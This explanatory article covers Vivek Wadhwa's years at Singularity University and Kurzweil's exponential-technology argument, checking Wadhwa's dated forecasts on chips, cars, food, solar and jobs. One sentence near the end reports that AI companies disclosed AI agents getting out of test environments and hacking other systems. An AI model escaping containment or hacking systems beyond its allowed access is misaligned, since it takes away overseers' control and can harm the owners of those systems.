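# Vivek Wadhwa, Singularity University and the exponential view of technology

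## Singularity University and Wadhwa's post there, 2009 to 2017

Vivek Wadhwa is an Indian-American software entrepreneur who became an academic and newspaper columnist. In December 2011 he joined the management of Singularity University (SU), a training organisation in Silicon Valley that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded three years earlier. SU taught executives and graduate students that many technologies improve exponentially, and that people who understand this can use them to fight hunger, disease and energy shortages. Wadhwa adopted most of that view and argued for it in his columns. He also came to think that the same technologies could destroy most jobs, end privacy and leave a few people in control of artificial intelligence (AI).

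### A software executive turned academic

Wadhwa, a native of Delhi, has a degree in computing from the University of Canberra and an MBA from New York University. At the investment bank CS First Boston he led the development of tools for writing large business programs, and in 1990 the bank spun that work off as Seer Technologies. He was Seer's chief technology officer as it grew into a "$118 million publicly traded company", according to the press release on his appointment at Singularity University (Singularity University, 2011). In 1997 he founded Relativity Technologies, a North Carolina company that sold software for modernising old programs in COBOL, a business programming language. He left in 2004 and entered academia in 2005 at Duke University's engineering school.

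By late 2011 Wadhwa had positions at Duke, Harvard Law School, Emory and Berkeley, advised several start-ups, and wrote for the Washington Post and Bloomberg BusinessWeek. His subject was entrepreneurs, especially immigrants, and he later campaigned over the technology industry's treatment of women. None of this work was research on robotics, genetics or AI. He knew how companies build and sell software, but he started out as a learner in most of the fields that SU covered.

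### What SU was

Kurzweil unveiled SU in *A university for the coming singularity* (2009), a talk at the TED conference in California that February. Diamandis told Pae (2009), in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, that the idea had come from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. SpaceRef's copy of the launch release, *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), dates the formal founding to 20 September 2008, at NASA's Ames Research Center near Mountain View. The director of Ames, Pete Worden, was one of the founders, and SU rented space in the centre's research park. Google was the first corporate sponsor.

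The founders planned a nine-week summer course covering ten fields, from nanotechnology to law and finance. Scientific American's article *Singularity University* put the tuition at $25,000 and the first intake at about 40 students, with a hope of 120 the next year. The course instead settled at ten weeks and 80 places, according to *SU General Briefing* (2012), a slide deck by Salim Ismail, SU's first executive director. Reason's *College of the Future* reported that the 2012 students came from 36 countries and had an average age of 31. They heard lectures, visited companies and then worked in teams on projects that were supposed to affect a billion people within ten years. One such project became Getaround, a service that lets car owners rent out their cars.

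Between summers SU sold shorter courses to executives. The launch plan had three-day and ten-day versions, and by 2012 the standard one lasted seven days. A Wired reporter who attended in December 2012 found about 80 people who had committed up to $12,000 each, according to a surviving copy of the article, Press and Appearances' *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013). A full class could therefore bring in close to a million dollars in a week. Sponsors provided some of SU's other funding. By the end of 2011 SU counted NASA, Autodesk, Cisco, Google, Nokia, the investment firm ePlanet Ventures and the Kauffman Foundation as founding partners. The Kauffman Foundation, a charity that promotes entrepreneurship, also gave several grants for Wadhwa's own research, according to Center for American Entrepreneurship's *Vivek Wadhwa*.

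SU was never accredited and awarded no degrees. It began as a nonprofit, but in July 2012 its leaders were considering a change, and Higher Ed Dive noted that California's records already listed a corporation called Singularity Education Group. In 2013 that corporation took over and kept "Singularity University" as its trading name. Wadhwa had joined about two years earlier, while SU was still a nonprofit. The new corporation is a benefit corporation, a for-profit form that California offers to businesses with a social purpose. Singularity University lists its income as contributions from individuals, investors and partner organisations, plus revenue from memberships, programmes and events. The journalist Frank Catalano thought it resembled "a modern iteration of a think tank, with paid events and programs", a description that EdSurge's *Singularity University raises 32m but faces uncertain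 future and a troubled past* (2018) quotes with approval.

### Three terms

SU's vocabulary runs together some claims that are better kept apart.

SU uses *exponential technology* to mean a technology whose performance, or performance per dollar, keeps doubling at a roughly steady interval. In his TED talk, Kurzweil illustrated the arithmetic by comparing thirty equal steps, which take you to 30, with thirty doublings, which take you to about a billion (2³⁰). According to DW's *Hyping the future*, the message at SU's events was that many technologies are growing this way at once, including computer chips, 3D printing, DNA manipulation and general-purpose robots. Kurzweil calls the underlying hypothesis the law of accelerating returns.

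Wadhwa's own first attempt at a definition was looser. In *Maybe There is Hope for Silicon Valley (and the World) After All*, Wadhwa (2010) described exponential technologies as those that grow "at light speeds" instead of gradually. This is not quite right, because steady doubling, not speed, makes growth exponential. A quantity that doubles every two years from a tiny base can seem unchanged for a decade, and a technology can improve very fast for a while without doubling on any schedule.

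In their 2012 book *Abundance*, Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler argue that advancing technology will end shortages of food, water, energy, health care and knowledge. Their thesis relies on the exponential claim, but it also requires that technology reach the people who most need it, who can still go without as it gets steadily cheaper.

*The singularity* is Kurzweil's name for a period, which he dates to 2045, when humans merge with machine intelligence far more capable than their own. He expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In his 2010 column, Wadhwa described 2045 as the point when people could upload their consciousness to the cloud, and added that SU "doesn't teach science fiction". The 2012 Wired reporter also found that SU did not teach the singularity, despite its name. One can accept the first of these three ideas and reject the other two. Wadhwa's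 optimism over the following years was mostly about abundance.

### From visitor to vice president

That 2010 column, for the website TechCrunch, describes Wadhwa's first visit to SU, which lasted a few hours. He had been complaining that Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs thought too small and cared too much about Facebook and Twitter apps. At SU he sat in on a robotics and AI class by Dan Barry, a former astronaut, and a lecture by Daniel Kraft, a physician, on stem cells and genome testing. He also saw a device meant to let paralysed people walk. He was "blown away" and urged the country's leading technologists, academics and politicians to spend a few days there. He admitted that he had assumed AI was a failed technology of the 1970s, and he was surprised to learn that Google's experimental car and even some toys relied on it.

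He also took much of what he heard on trust. Ismail told him that student projects had led to four new companies in 2009 and fifteen in 2010, and Wadhwa repeated both numbers. In his 2012 briefing, Ismail gave the 2010 figure as ten. Perhaps some of the fifteen had folded or never become companies. Wadhwa was a columnist on his first visit and could hardly have checked the numbers.

Wadhwa then seems to have had some looser connection with SU. The interviewer Nikola Danaylov recalled meeting him there in the summer of 2011 (Danaylov, 2012, *Vivek Wadhwa*). A World Economic Forum biography, *Vivek Wadhwa*, lists the vice-presidency at the top and "Faculty Member and Adviser" further down, a title that looks left over from an earlier arrangement.

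On 1 December 2011, SU announced Wadhwa's appointment as Vice President of Academics and Innovation, a new position overseeing faculty, curriculum development and international outreach. Diamandis, then chairman, said Wadhwa would build up the academic and research programmes. Wadhwa said he joined because SU was "one of the few institutions in the world that can positively impact humanity", as it taught present and future leaders about exponentially advancing technologies. He said few people knew how fast robotics, AI, medicine, biotechnology and computing were advancing, or how they were converging.

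On the same day, Singularity University announced that Wadhwa had accepted a fellowship at Stanford's Arthur and Toni Rembe Rock Center for Corporate Governance and would act as a "bridge" between the two institutions. SU did not specify what this would involve, and the fellowship did not make Stanford a partner in SU's courses. Wadhwa also kept his ties to Duke, Harvard, Emory and Berkeley, so the SU vice-presidency is unlikely to have taken up all his time.

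### Academic management without degrees

Singularity University had no degree requirements, examinations, tenure or accreditation visits, which are the main concerns of the person in charge of academics at an ordinary university. *When the professor works at Google* (Hagel and Brown, 2013), an admiring article by two business writers, gives the clearest account of what it had instead.

SU divided its teaching into 12 tracks. Each had a part-time chair and some part-time advisers, who were meant to follow the field through personal contacts and find new people worth hearing. About 160 guest lecturers came each year, and 40 per cent of the list changed annually. The core faculty reviewed every lecture every few months, and in some tracks up to 85 per cent of the curriculum changed each year. SU chose lecturers partly for their ability to excite non-experts.

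Running academics at SU was closer to editing a magazine or programming a conference than to being a dean. The job involved telling real developments from fads, finding people who could explain them, and dropping stale lectures. Wadhwa's background suited that work rather well, since he had a columnist's contacts and had managed companies. Hagel and Brown saw the turnover as a strength, because a permanent faculty would defend its old subjects. They did not discuss the drawback that lecturers who came for a day, chosen partly for enthusiasm, had little reason to check what SU had taught about the future five years before.

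Wadhwa was also not the only person in the role. In May 2012, half a year after SU had given him oversight of faculty, Ismail listed Barry, the astronaut whose class had impressed Wadhwa in 2010, as head of faculty. It is unclear how the two men divided the work.

### The later titles

Wadhwa's title changed several times, and the changes have to be dated from the short biographies that accompanied his talks and articles. In March 2012 Danaylov still listed him as vice president of academics and innovation. The Independent's *Vivek Wadhwa* gives the next version, vice president of innovation and research, as does Open to Debate's *Vivek Wadhwa*, with a plural "Innovations". The Open to Debate biography mentions a 2013 honour from Time magazine but not his September 2014 book on women in technology, so it was probably written between the two.

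Asia Society's *Vivek Wadhwa on 'Subtle Discrimination' and the Coming 'Star Trek Future'*, an interview from a series that runs every May, described him as a "distinguished fellow of policy and research". By the same reasoning, the interview dates from May 2013 or May 2014, so the fellowship may have overlapped with the second vice-presidency. After the book came out, MBRF's *Vivek Wadhwa* still described him as overseeing research at SU. In January 2015 the NZ Herald called him a "distinguished scholar" at SU.

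In 2016 he became a distinguished fellow and professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Silicon Valley campus, a position he described to WRAL TechWire as full-time. He planned to turn a workshop on "exponential innovation", which he had developed with his son Tarun, into a regular course for students on all the university's campuses. He thus took the exponential material to a university that, unlike SU, grants degrees. By 2017 he was an adjunct at SU. His roles at SU had shifted overall from management towards affiliation, although the titles don't show how many days a year he spent there.

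### A converted pessimist

Wadhwa gave his fullest account of his change of mind in January 2015, in a review of *Bold*, the second book by Diamandis and Kotler. Most of the review explains the "six Ds", the book's framework for how digital technologies upend industries, but Wadhwa first wrote that he used to be pessimistic about the future. He had feared overpopulation, worldwide shortages of food, water and energy, pandemics, and the bankruptcy of health care and social welfare systems. About three years before the review, he wrote, he had joined the faculty of "what is effectively an 'abundance think-tank'" and learned there that the future Diamandis described was coming true faster than expected.

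The story of Wadhwa's conversion is a little too neat. His enthusiasm for SU dates from his visit in October 2010, fourteen months before his appointment, which counts against the suspicion that his good opinion came from the job. But the conversion was incomplete, and he seems to have been persuaded repeatedly without settling the matter. A week after the appointment, he published a Washington Post column called "DNA: The next big hacking frontier", which is listed in *Articles*, the index on his website. Late in 2012, introducing an email exchange with Kurzweil in VentureBeat's *Ray Kurzweil on the future workforce*, he wrote that he usually ran out of arguments in his long debates with SU's founders and that "their optimism always wins me over — until it wears off".

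Wadhwa was praising a book by the co-founder of an organisation to which he belonged. He disclosed the connection in the review, where he named SU, said that he had joined its faculty, identified Diamandis as a founder and referred to "my futurist colleagues". But saying that he had joined the faculty understated his role. He did not mention that he had come in as a vice president in charge of the academic programme, or that Diamandis had welcomed him as chairman, and he did not say whether SU was paying him when he wrote the review.

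He did criticise the book in the review. He wrote that *Bold* "looks only on the bright side" and that SU's futurists were overlooking legal and ethical risks as well as the loss of most jobs. This criticism is some evidence of his independence, and better evidence than the disclosure. On abundance, though, the review is less independent than it seems. Wadhwa had learned at SU, which Diamandis had co-founded to teach his forecast of abundance, that the forecast was coming true, and disclosing this does not make it more likely to be right.

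## The exponential argument Wadhwa took from Kurzweil, and how its forecasts fared

Wadhwa made his fullest case for that forecast in one chapter of *The Driver in the Driverless Car* (2017), which he wrote with the technology writer Alex Salkever. Their argument starts with computer chips and ends with upheaval in every field, which they expect to be both dangerous and welcome. Most of the reasoning is Kurzweil's, as they acknowledge, and Wadhwa mainly applied it to more things.

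### From computer chips to everything

The argument begins with Moore's law, which Wadhwa and Salkever state as a doubling every eighteen months of the number of transistors on a given area of chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Eighteen months was other people's estimate of how long the speed of the fastest chips took to double, according to the science writer Adam Becker (2025) in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Over a decade, doubling every eighteen months gives a factor of about 100, while doubling every two years gives 32.

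Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one case of an older pattern. His law of accelerating returns holds that the basic measures of an information technology, meaning its capacity and what a dollar buys, follow predictable exponential paths. Engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, so each advance speeds up the next. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) traces the pattern in computing back to the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census.

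Wadhwa and Salkever conclude from this that a field starts to advance exponentially once computers can process its subject matter, as genomics did when biologists turned DNA into data.

Wadhwa and Salkever accepted that no single technology can keep doubling. Each follows an S-curve, improving exponentially at first and then slowing as it nears its limits, and they thought silicon chips might reach theirs within five to ten years. But Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth way of building computers, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and each had taken over as the one before it reached its limits. Wadhwa and Salkever expected this to happen again, and their candidates included graphics processors, stacked chips, graphene and quantum computers.

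The last step in the argument is convergence. In Big Think's 2017 video *What Will Your Life Be Like in 2027?*, Wadhwa said that exponential technologies disrupt whole industries when they combine. His example was the drone. Toy helicopters had existed for years, but they became steady enough to carry goods only when engineers added cheap chips and a little AI.

The six Ds, the framework from *Bold*, are much the same argument, framed for business audiences. Digitisation is followed by deception, while the doublings are still too small to notice, and then by disruption of the existing industry. Demonetisation follows as the price falls towards zero, dematerialisation as objects such as cameras turn into apps, and democratisation as nearly everyone gets access. Wicher (2019), in *Digitization*, writes that SU presented the six Ds in its programmes and that leaders there "quickly grasp the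 inevitable". But only the deceptive stage follows from the arithmetic of doubling. The last three Ds are claims about prices and access, and a company with a patent or a monopoly can delay these changes for a long time.

Wadhwa and Salkever write that Moore's law applies "not just to smartphones and PCs but to everything". Kurzweil, however, wrote in 2010 that his law does not cover technologies outside information, and he complained about critics who asked what had become of the eight-blade razor. His reason for the restriction was that computing, storing or sending a bit takes very few resources, so engineers can keep finding ways round the limits of any one technique, while growing a meal or heating a house takes a good deal of energy and material whatever the method. Wadhwa would presumably answer that everything is turning into information, as he told Big Think, but a farm that digitizes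 its records still needs energy and material to grow food.

### The genome and the chessboard

The chapter uses the human genome as an example. Wadhwa and Salkever write that when Craig Venter's team announced it had decoded 1 per cent, doubters complained of slow progress, but Kurzweil declared the team halfway there. Going from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent is a hundredfold rise, and so is going from 1 per cent to 100. Each step takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so the two take equal time if the doubling time is constant.

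Whether 1 per cent is "halfway", though, depends on where the counting starts. Counted from 0.0001 per cent, it is a ten-thousandfold rise, which takes 13.3 doublings, so the team is two thirds of the way. Counted from 0.1 per cent, the team is only a third of the way. In either case, 6.6 doublings remain. Multiplying them by the doubling time gives the time left, so the predicted finishing date depends on the assumption that the doubling time will hold.

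Kurzweil's own version has a firmer starting point, because "halfway" meant halfway through a published schedule, which the project met. In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) told the story about the public Human Genome Project, not Venter's team. He said scientists had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome in 1989 and 1 per cent by the middle of the fifteen-year project, which left seven doublings at roughly one a year. He repeated this in *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 op-ed in The Christian Science Monitor.

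Sequencing then improved faster than the argument requires. Its cost fell faster than the cost of computing, according to figures in Discover's *Genomics has bad news for the singularity*. This supports Wadhwa's view that a digitised field can improve exponentially. It also suggests that genomics had other sources of progress, since cheaper computing alone could hardly make sequencing costs fall faster than computing costs.

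Treatments have been harder to speed up. In the 2007 talk, Kurzweil cited torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug that turns off a single enzyme, as an example of reprogramming biology. According to a footnote in the published version, development had stopped in 2006 after excess deaths in the final trials. However fast genetic data doubled, researchers still had to give people the drug and wait to discover this risk.

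The chess story changed more in the retelling. Wadhwa and Salkever write that Kurzweil calculated that a computer would be able to run through all combinations of "100,000 possible board layouts" in seconds by about 1998. Chess has vastly more positions than that. The number may be a garbled version of Kurzweil's estimate of how many positions a human master knows. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said he had asked how many moves ahead a champion must look, and when special-purpose chess machines would be fast enough to look that far. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a year before the forecast date.

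This is Kurzweil's method at its best, because he named a quantity, a threshold and a date. But in *Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) shows how much hardware the improvement in computer chess took. Ratings rose steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is about 23 doublings for 1,900 points, or some 80 points per doubling if hardware gets all the credit, though Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas. Becker cites a 2022 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia, which similarly found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement in Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. People who hear that computing power grows exponentially may easily assume that its benefits do too.

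### Can the doubling last?

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that exponential growth always exhausts or disrupts itself. He starts from Kurzweil's estimate that the twentieth century's progress would take twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, and that the same amount would then take fourteen years, then seven. Bess keeps halving that time, and after fifteen rounds, about 27 years on, a century of change takes eight hours.

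Some of the absurdity here comes from Bess's own reasoning, because a steadily doubling rate of change doesn't keep halving the intervals. In the 2007 talk, Kurzweil said the rate doubles every decade. On that assumption, the successive rounds take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth still takes almost a year. A twentieth century's worth of change every year is hard to believe, but it is far less extreme than one every eight hours. Bess's other example, a nuclear chain reaction, is better, because the number of splitting atoms really does double until the fuel runs out or the explosion blows it apart.

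Kurzweil and Wadhwa respond to this by pointing to a succession of S-curves. Kurzweil argues that when one technique nears its limit, the slowdown itself creates pressure to find the next. That describes a century of computing fairly well, but the pressure doesn't guarantee that a next technique exists. Becker's counterexample is the human speed record, which climbed exponentially as trains overtook horses, and then cars, aeroplanes and rockets took over in turn. The Apollo 10 crew reached 24,816 miles an hour in 1969, and the curve then flattened because nobody found a cheaper way to go faster. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier successions would have predicted far higher speeds than people have since reached.

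Wadhwa and Salkever open their chapter with a similar case, Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew between New York and London in about three hours. Airlines found it too expensive to run, and its sonic boom angered people on the ground. They conclude that a leap needs the right conditions, including dissatisfaction with what already exists, and they mention Elon Musk's Hyperloop, a scheme for sending passengers through tubes, as one attempt to do better. (Hyperloop One, the best-known company working on the idea, closed at the end of 2023.) Kurzweil could set Concorde aside because it isn't an information technology, but Wadhwa can't do so as easily, because transport is on his list of fields that cheap computing will transform. His succession argument generalises from five ways of building a computer to food, energy and medicine, where nobody has shown a comparable series.

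Becker also disputes the word "law". Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew about two-million-fold, but economists at Stanford and MIT found that the industry needed eighteen times the research effort to maintain the same rate, which Becker calls diminishing returns. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer on Intel's board, told him that the cost per transistor had risen in the latest generations, even as the number in each package kept growing. This matters for Wadhwa because abundance depends on falling prices.

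Even within information technology, the record is mixed. Kurzweil said in 2007 that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. According to Becker, the best non-invasive scans of living brains were not noticeably sharper in 2024 than in 2000.

John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". Early in 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 102 of them (94 per cent) correct or essentially correct. That October he counted 147 and called 127 of them (86 per cent) correct or essentially correct. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a few years.

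Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in shirt pockets as fulfilling this. He also counted three-dimensional chips as "commonly used" in 2009, even though he cited analysts who expected the main new type to reach only 6 per cent of the market by 2015. Becker notes that some independent estimates of his accuracy are much lower. Kurzweil admits some failures, and told Fortune (2017) that he had wrongly expected self-driving cars by 2009. Diamandis nonetheless repeated Kurzweil's flattering score, as the programmer Dan Luu points out in a review of futurists' records. Wadhwa and Salkever's chapter mentions Kurzweil's successful predictions about chess and the genome but none of his misses.

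### Wadhwa's own dates

Wadhwa was more willing than most futurists to put dates and prices on his predictions, and most of those dates have passed or are close.

The book forecast that by 2023 smartphones, specifically the "iPhone 11 or 12", would have more computing power than the human brain. Apple rated the AI circuits of the iPhone 12 at 11 trillion operations a second, and those of the iPhone 15 Pro, its best phone of 2023, at 35 trillion. Kurzweil put the brain at between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith gave a wider range, from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion, and thought 1,000 trillion was more likely than not to be enough. The 2023 phone exceeds the bottom of Carlsmith's range but reaches only about a third of Kurzweil's minimum.

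By most estimates, the forecast failed, though by less than one might expect. Becker would say the comparison means little because a brain cell does far more than a switch, and he cites a 2008 study suggesting that the brain's power could be ten million times Kurzweil's highest figure.

Wadhwa and Salkever expected tablets as powerful as the iPads of 2017 to cost less than $30 within five years. In 2022 Amazon's cheapest new tablet, the Fire 7, had a list price of $60 and was slower than a 2017 iPad. They seem to have assumed that tablet prices would fall as fast as chip prices, though the price of a tablet also has to cover its screen, battery, case and retail costs.

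Wadhwa told Big Think to imagine self-driving electric cars in 2025 that cost $15,000 to $20,000 and had a range of up to 200 miles. He was right about the electric part, at least in China. BYD has sold its small Seagull there for around $10,000 since 2023, with an official range of about 190 miles, but the car does not drive itself.

Driverless cars have arrived, but as a taxi service. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This strongly supports what Wadhwa said about safety. But Wadhwa and Salkever had written in 2017 that robots already drove better than people "at least on the highways",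 and Waymo ran into trouble on freeways. In November 2026 California barred its cars from them after several had entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Self-driving trucks, which Wadhwa thought very likely by about 2022, began regular driverless freight runs in Texas only in 2025, and on a small scale.

His forecasts for food and energy fared worse. He expected vertical farms, which grow crops indoors under LED lamps, to help provide "almost unlimited food" within five to ten years. Of two of the best-funded American vertical farming companies, Bowery closed in 2024 and Plenty filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

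Wadhwa said solar power was six doublings from meeting all the world's energy needs, at less than two years per doubling, and would do so by about 2030. That implies a starting share of about 1.6 per cent, which roughly fits solar's share of electricity in 2017 but is too high for its share of all energy. By 2024 solar supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, according to the energy think tank Ember. That is a little over two doublings in seven years, when his forecast required at least three and a half. The growth was still remarkable, and he was right that it would continue whatever Washington did about coal.

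He also said he wouldn't be surprised if he could order a household robot for about $10,000 by 2025 or 2027. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for one at $20,000, with human operators guiding it remotely through chores it could not yet do alone. In the same passage he expected assistants like Samantha, the talking computer in the film *Her*, to start appearing in apps within seven to ten years, and they arrived on time or slightly early.

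In a footnote to the 2017 book, Wadhwa cautioned that software had failed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and that robots could not fold a basket of laundry. Both statements were true then but have since dated. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a persona. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes.

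Kurzweil had expected machines to pass for human by 2029, so this forecast came true early. But he had expected researchers to do it by scanning the brain and copying its workings, and they did it by training very large networks on text. Because he was wrong about the method, the forecast's success is only weak evidence for his argument. The result also counts against Becker's view that scientists' poor understanding of the brain is a reason to think human-level AI is far away.

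### A steeper curve with different engines

AI is now improving faster than the chip curve in Wadhwa's book, a doubling every eighteen months, or about 1.6-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also reports in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

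Better chips account for only part of this. At Moore's two-year pace, they contribute about 1.4-fold a year, and most of the rest of the growth in computing power has to come from buying more of them. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the rise in those companies' capital spending at 77 per cent in a year. Multiplying 1.4 by 1.77 gives just under 2.5. The fit is partly luck, since that money also pays for land and buildings, and other companies buy chips too, but the proportions are probably about right. Spending cannot rise by three quarters every year for long. Epoch AI's estimate for growth in 2023 was sixfold, so the pace has already slowed.

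The faster fall in the cost of a given result comes more from better methods. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. This fits Kurzweil's idea that technologies help to build their successors, and is some evidence against Becker's view that ideas keep getting harder to find. It gives less support to the chapter's reliance on Moore's law, because the doubling time for transistors doesn't predict how quickly researchers will find better algorithms.

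## Promise and danger together: Wadhwa's warnings, 2014 to 2026

Wadhwa's warnings start from the same premise as his forecasts, that technology will keep speeding up. If it does, anything that adapts slowly will fall behind. In 2014 he wrote about two examples, the law and the workforce.

### Law and work fall behind

Wadhwa listed gaps in American law in *Laws and Ethics Can't Keep Pace with Technology*, published in MIT Technology Review in April 2014. Employers could get into trouble for asking job applicants about their religion, but could use social media to screen them by their beliefs. Lenders could not discriminate by race, but could turn someone down for having Facebook friends with bad payment histories. A 2008 act barred the use of genetic information in health insurance and hiring, but not in life, disability or long-term-care insurance.

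Wadhwa took his explanation from Preeta Bansal, a former White House lawyer, who held that law at its best is ethics a society has already agreed on, so it can't be written until people agree. After the printing press was invented, people argued for some 300 years about who owned ideas before Britain passed a copyright statute. Wadhwa thought technology now changed too quickly for such a slow process.

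Some of the column has aged well. Regulators had objected to the accuracy of the health reports that the genetic-testing company 23andMe sold, and Wadhwa answered that what businesses did with the data was the bigger question. In 2025 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, and the DNA records of about 15 million customers went up for sale. (His guess that reading a genome might cost less than a cup of coffee by 2020 was off by several hundred dollars.)

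That July, Wadhwa (2014) turned to jobs in *We're heading into a jobless future, no matter what the government does*. He answered Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, who believed that governments could create enough work for everyone who needed it. He also returned to a 2012 debate with Kurzweil, who had argued that automation destroys existing jobs while new ones appear in industries nobody foresaw. Wadhwa accepted this, but he thought the new jobs would need more skill and that most displaced workers could not retrain in time. He expected American and European jobs to increase at first, as manufacturing came back from China, but he gave human workers "another 10 to 15 years" at best.

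This argument supports a narrower conclusion than his. If older workers can't learn the new jobs, a generation suffers, but the next one can train for them. Work runs out only if machines do the skilled jobs too, and apart from medical diagnosis he mostly described robots doing "grunt work". In 2024, the early end of his range, American unemployment was about 4 per cent. China, which he considered "out of time", installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots that year and was still the largest manufacturer. But his range runs to 2029, and it now looks more plausible that machines will do skilled jobs. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports on programming, a skilled occupation where AI already does much of the work.

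Wadhwa saw only one solution, a working week of 10 to 20 hours, which people could afford because prices would collapse. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 10 at the same hourly wage can keep the same standard of living only if prices, including rent, fall by three quarters. He may have recognized this difficulty, because his list of articles for July 2015 includes "We need a new version of capitalism for the jobless future".

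### Star Trek or Mad Max

In their 2017 book, Wadhwa and Salkever describe a Star Trek future, in which technology meets everyone's needs and people devote themselves to knowledge, and a Mad Max future, in which civilisation destroys itself. In their view, inequality could lead to the second. People judge their lives by how they are doing relative to others, so they can grow angry even while their houses get bigger, and enough anger could bring down the institutions that progress depends on. They blame much of the rage of the 2016 elections on a feeling of powerlessness that had grown since the arrival of the microprocessor.

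Wadhwa put it better in a talk at Stanford shortly before the book came out. According to MedCity News, he described a world of plentiful food, nearly free transport and perfect health, then one of mass unemployment, constant recording and dependence on robots. "It's exactly the same future," he told the audience. The driverless taxi that gives a nearly free ride also puts a driver out of work, whereas the film titles suggest that society picks one set of machines or the other.

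The book offers three questions to ask of any technology: whether it can benefit everyone equally, what its risks and rewards are, and whether it promotes autonomy or dependence. In the talk, he compared the last question to asking whether something is like a drug, which is pleasant until you need it.

Driverless cars are one of the book's examples. On the first question, they could give mobility to people who are blind or too old to drive. They could do the same for poor people if the cost of a ride falls to "practically zero", as Wadhwa predicted in Carnegie Council's *The Driver in the Driverless Car with Vivek Wadhwa* (2017). But millions of Americans drive for a living and would not benefit equally. On the second, Waymo's safety record is a large reward, but the risks include lost jobs, deaths from software faults and cars that record everything around them. Wadhwa and Salkever also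 ask whether a car should drive off a cliff, killing its passenger, to spare a busload of children.

Wadhwa and Salkever discuss self-driving cars mainly under the third question, where the answer varies from person to person. Someone who could never drive gains autonomy. Someone who gives up a car comes to rely on a company that sets the fare and knows about every trip. That person may one day have no alternative, since Wadhwa expected a debate about banning human drivers. Wadhwa favoured self-driving cars, and called a July 2016 column "I feared my self-driving car — until I let go of the wheel". Barbara Kiser wrote in a Nature review, quoted on the publisher's page for their book, that not all readers would share his enthusiasm.

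The questions are a decent checklist, but they provide no way to weigh lives saved against jobs lost. The first is also hard to use. Almost any technology has the potential to benefit everyone, but hardly any benefits everyone equally, so the answer depends on whether one stresses "potential" or "equally". For cars, most of the answers depend on fares, ownership and insurance, which are matters of policy and would differ between two cities using identical vehicles.

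### What he feared from AI

Wadhwa and Salkever call AI both the most important breakthrough in modern computing and "the most dangerous technology ever created by man". The dangers in the book's introduction are joblessness, the end of privacy, invasive medical records, eugenics and worsening inequality. All of these could happen even if machines did exactly what their owners wanted. On superhuman intelligence, they write only that it is a far harder problem than chess and that its date "remains uncertain". The second edition's index lists one page for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and five for how AI will affect people's lives and take their jobs.

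In a September 2017 interview, Joanne Myers of the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics think tank, mentioned people who thought robots were a threat to human existence and asked Wadhwa to talk about that. He talked about eyeglasses, hip replacements and retinal implants, and then said that what terrified him was gene editing. At Stanford he had warned of drones that could pick a face out of a crowd and kill that person, but that warning was about what armies will do with machines under their control.

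This was a reasonable priority in 2017, when AI systems could not do much on their own, but it left him with little to say about a problem that has since become practical. Reuters (December 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

### From screens to Silicon Valley

In April 2018 Wadhwa published a Washington Post column called "I was wrong. Too much tech is ruining lives." The titles on his website show that he stayed with the subject into the summer, when he compared workplace technology to a slot machine. This was a new kind of harm for him because, unlike automation, which is imposed on workers, it came from phones that people pick up themselves. That was awkward for a writer who had declared his belief in "the power of choice" a year earlier. His gloom didn't last, and in January 2019 he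 published "This is how our lives are getting to be more like 'Star Trek'".

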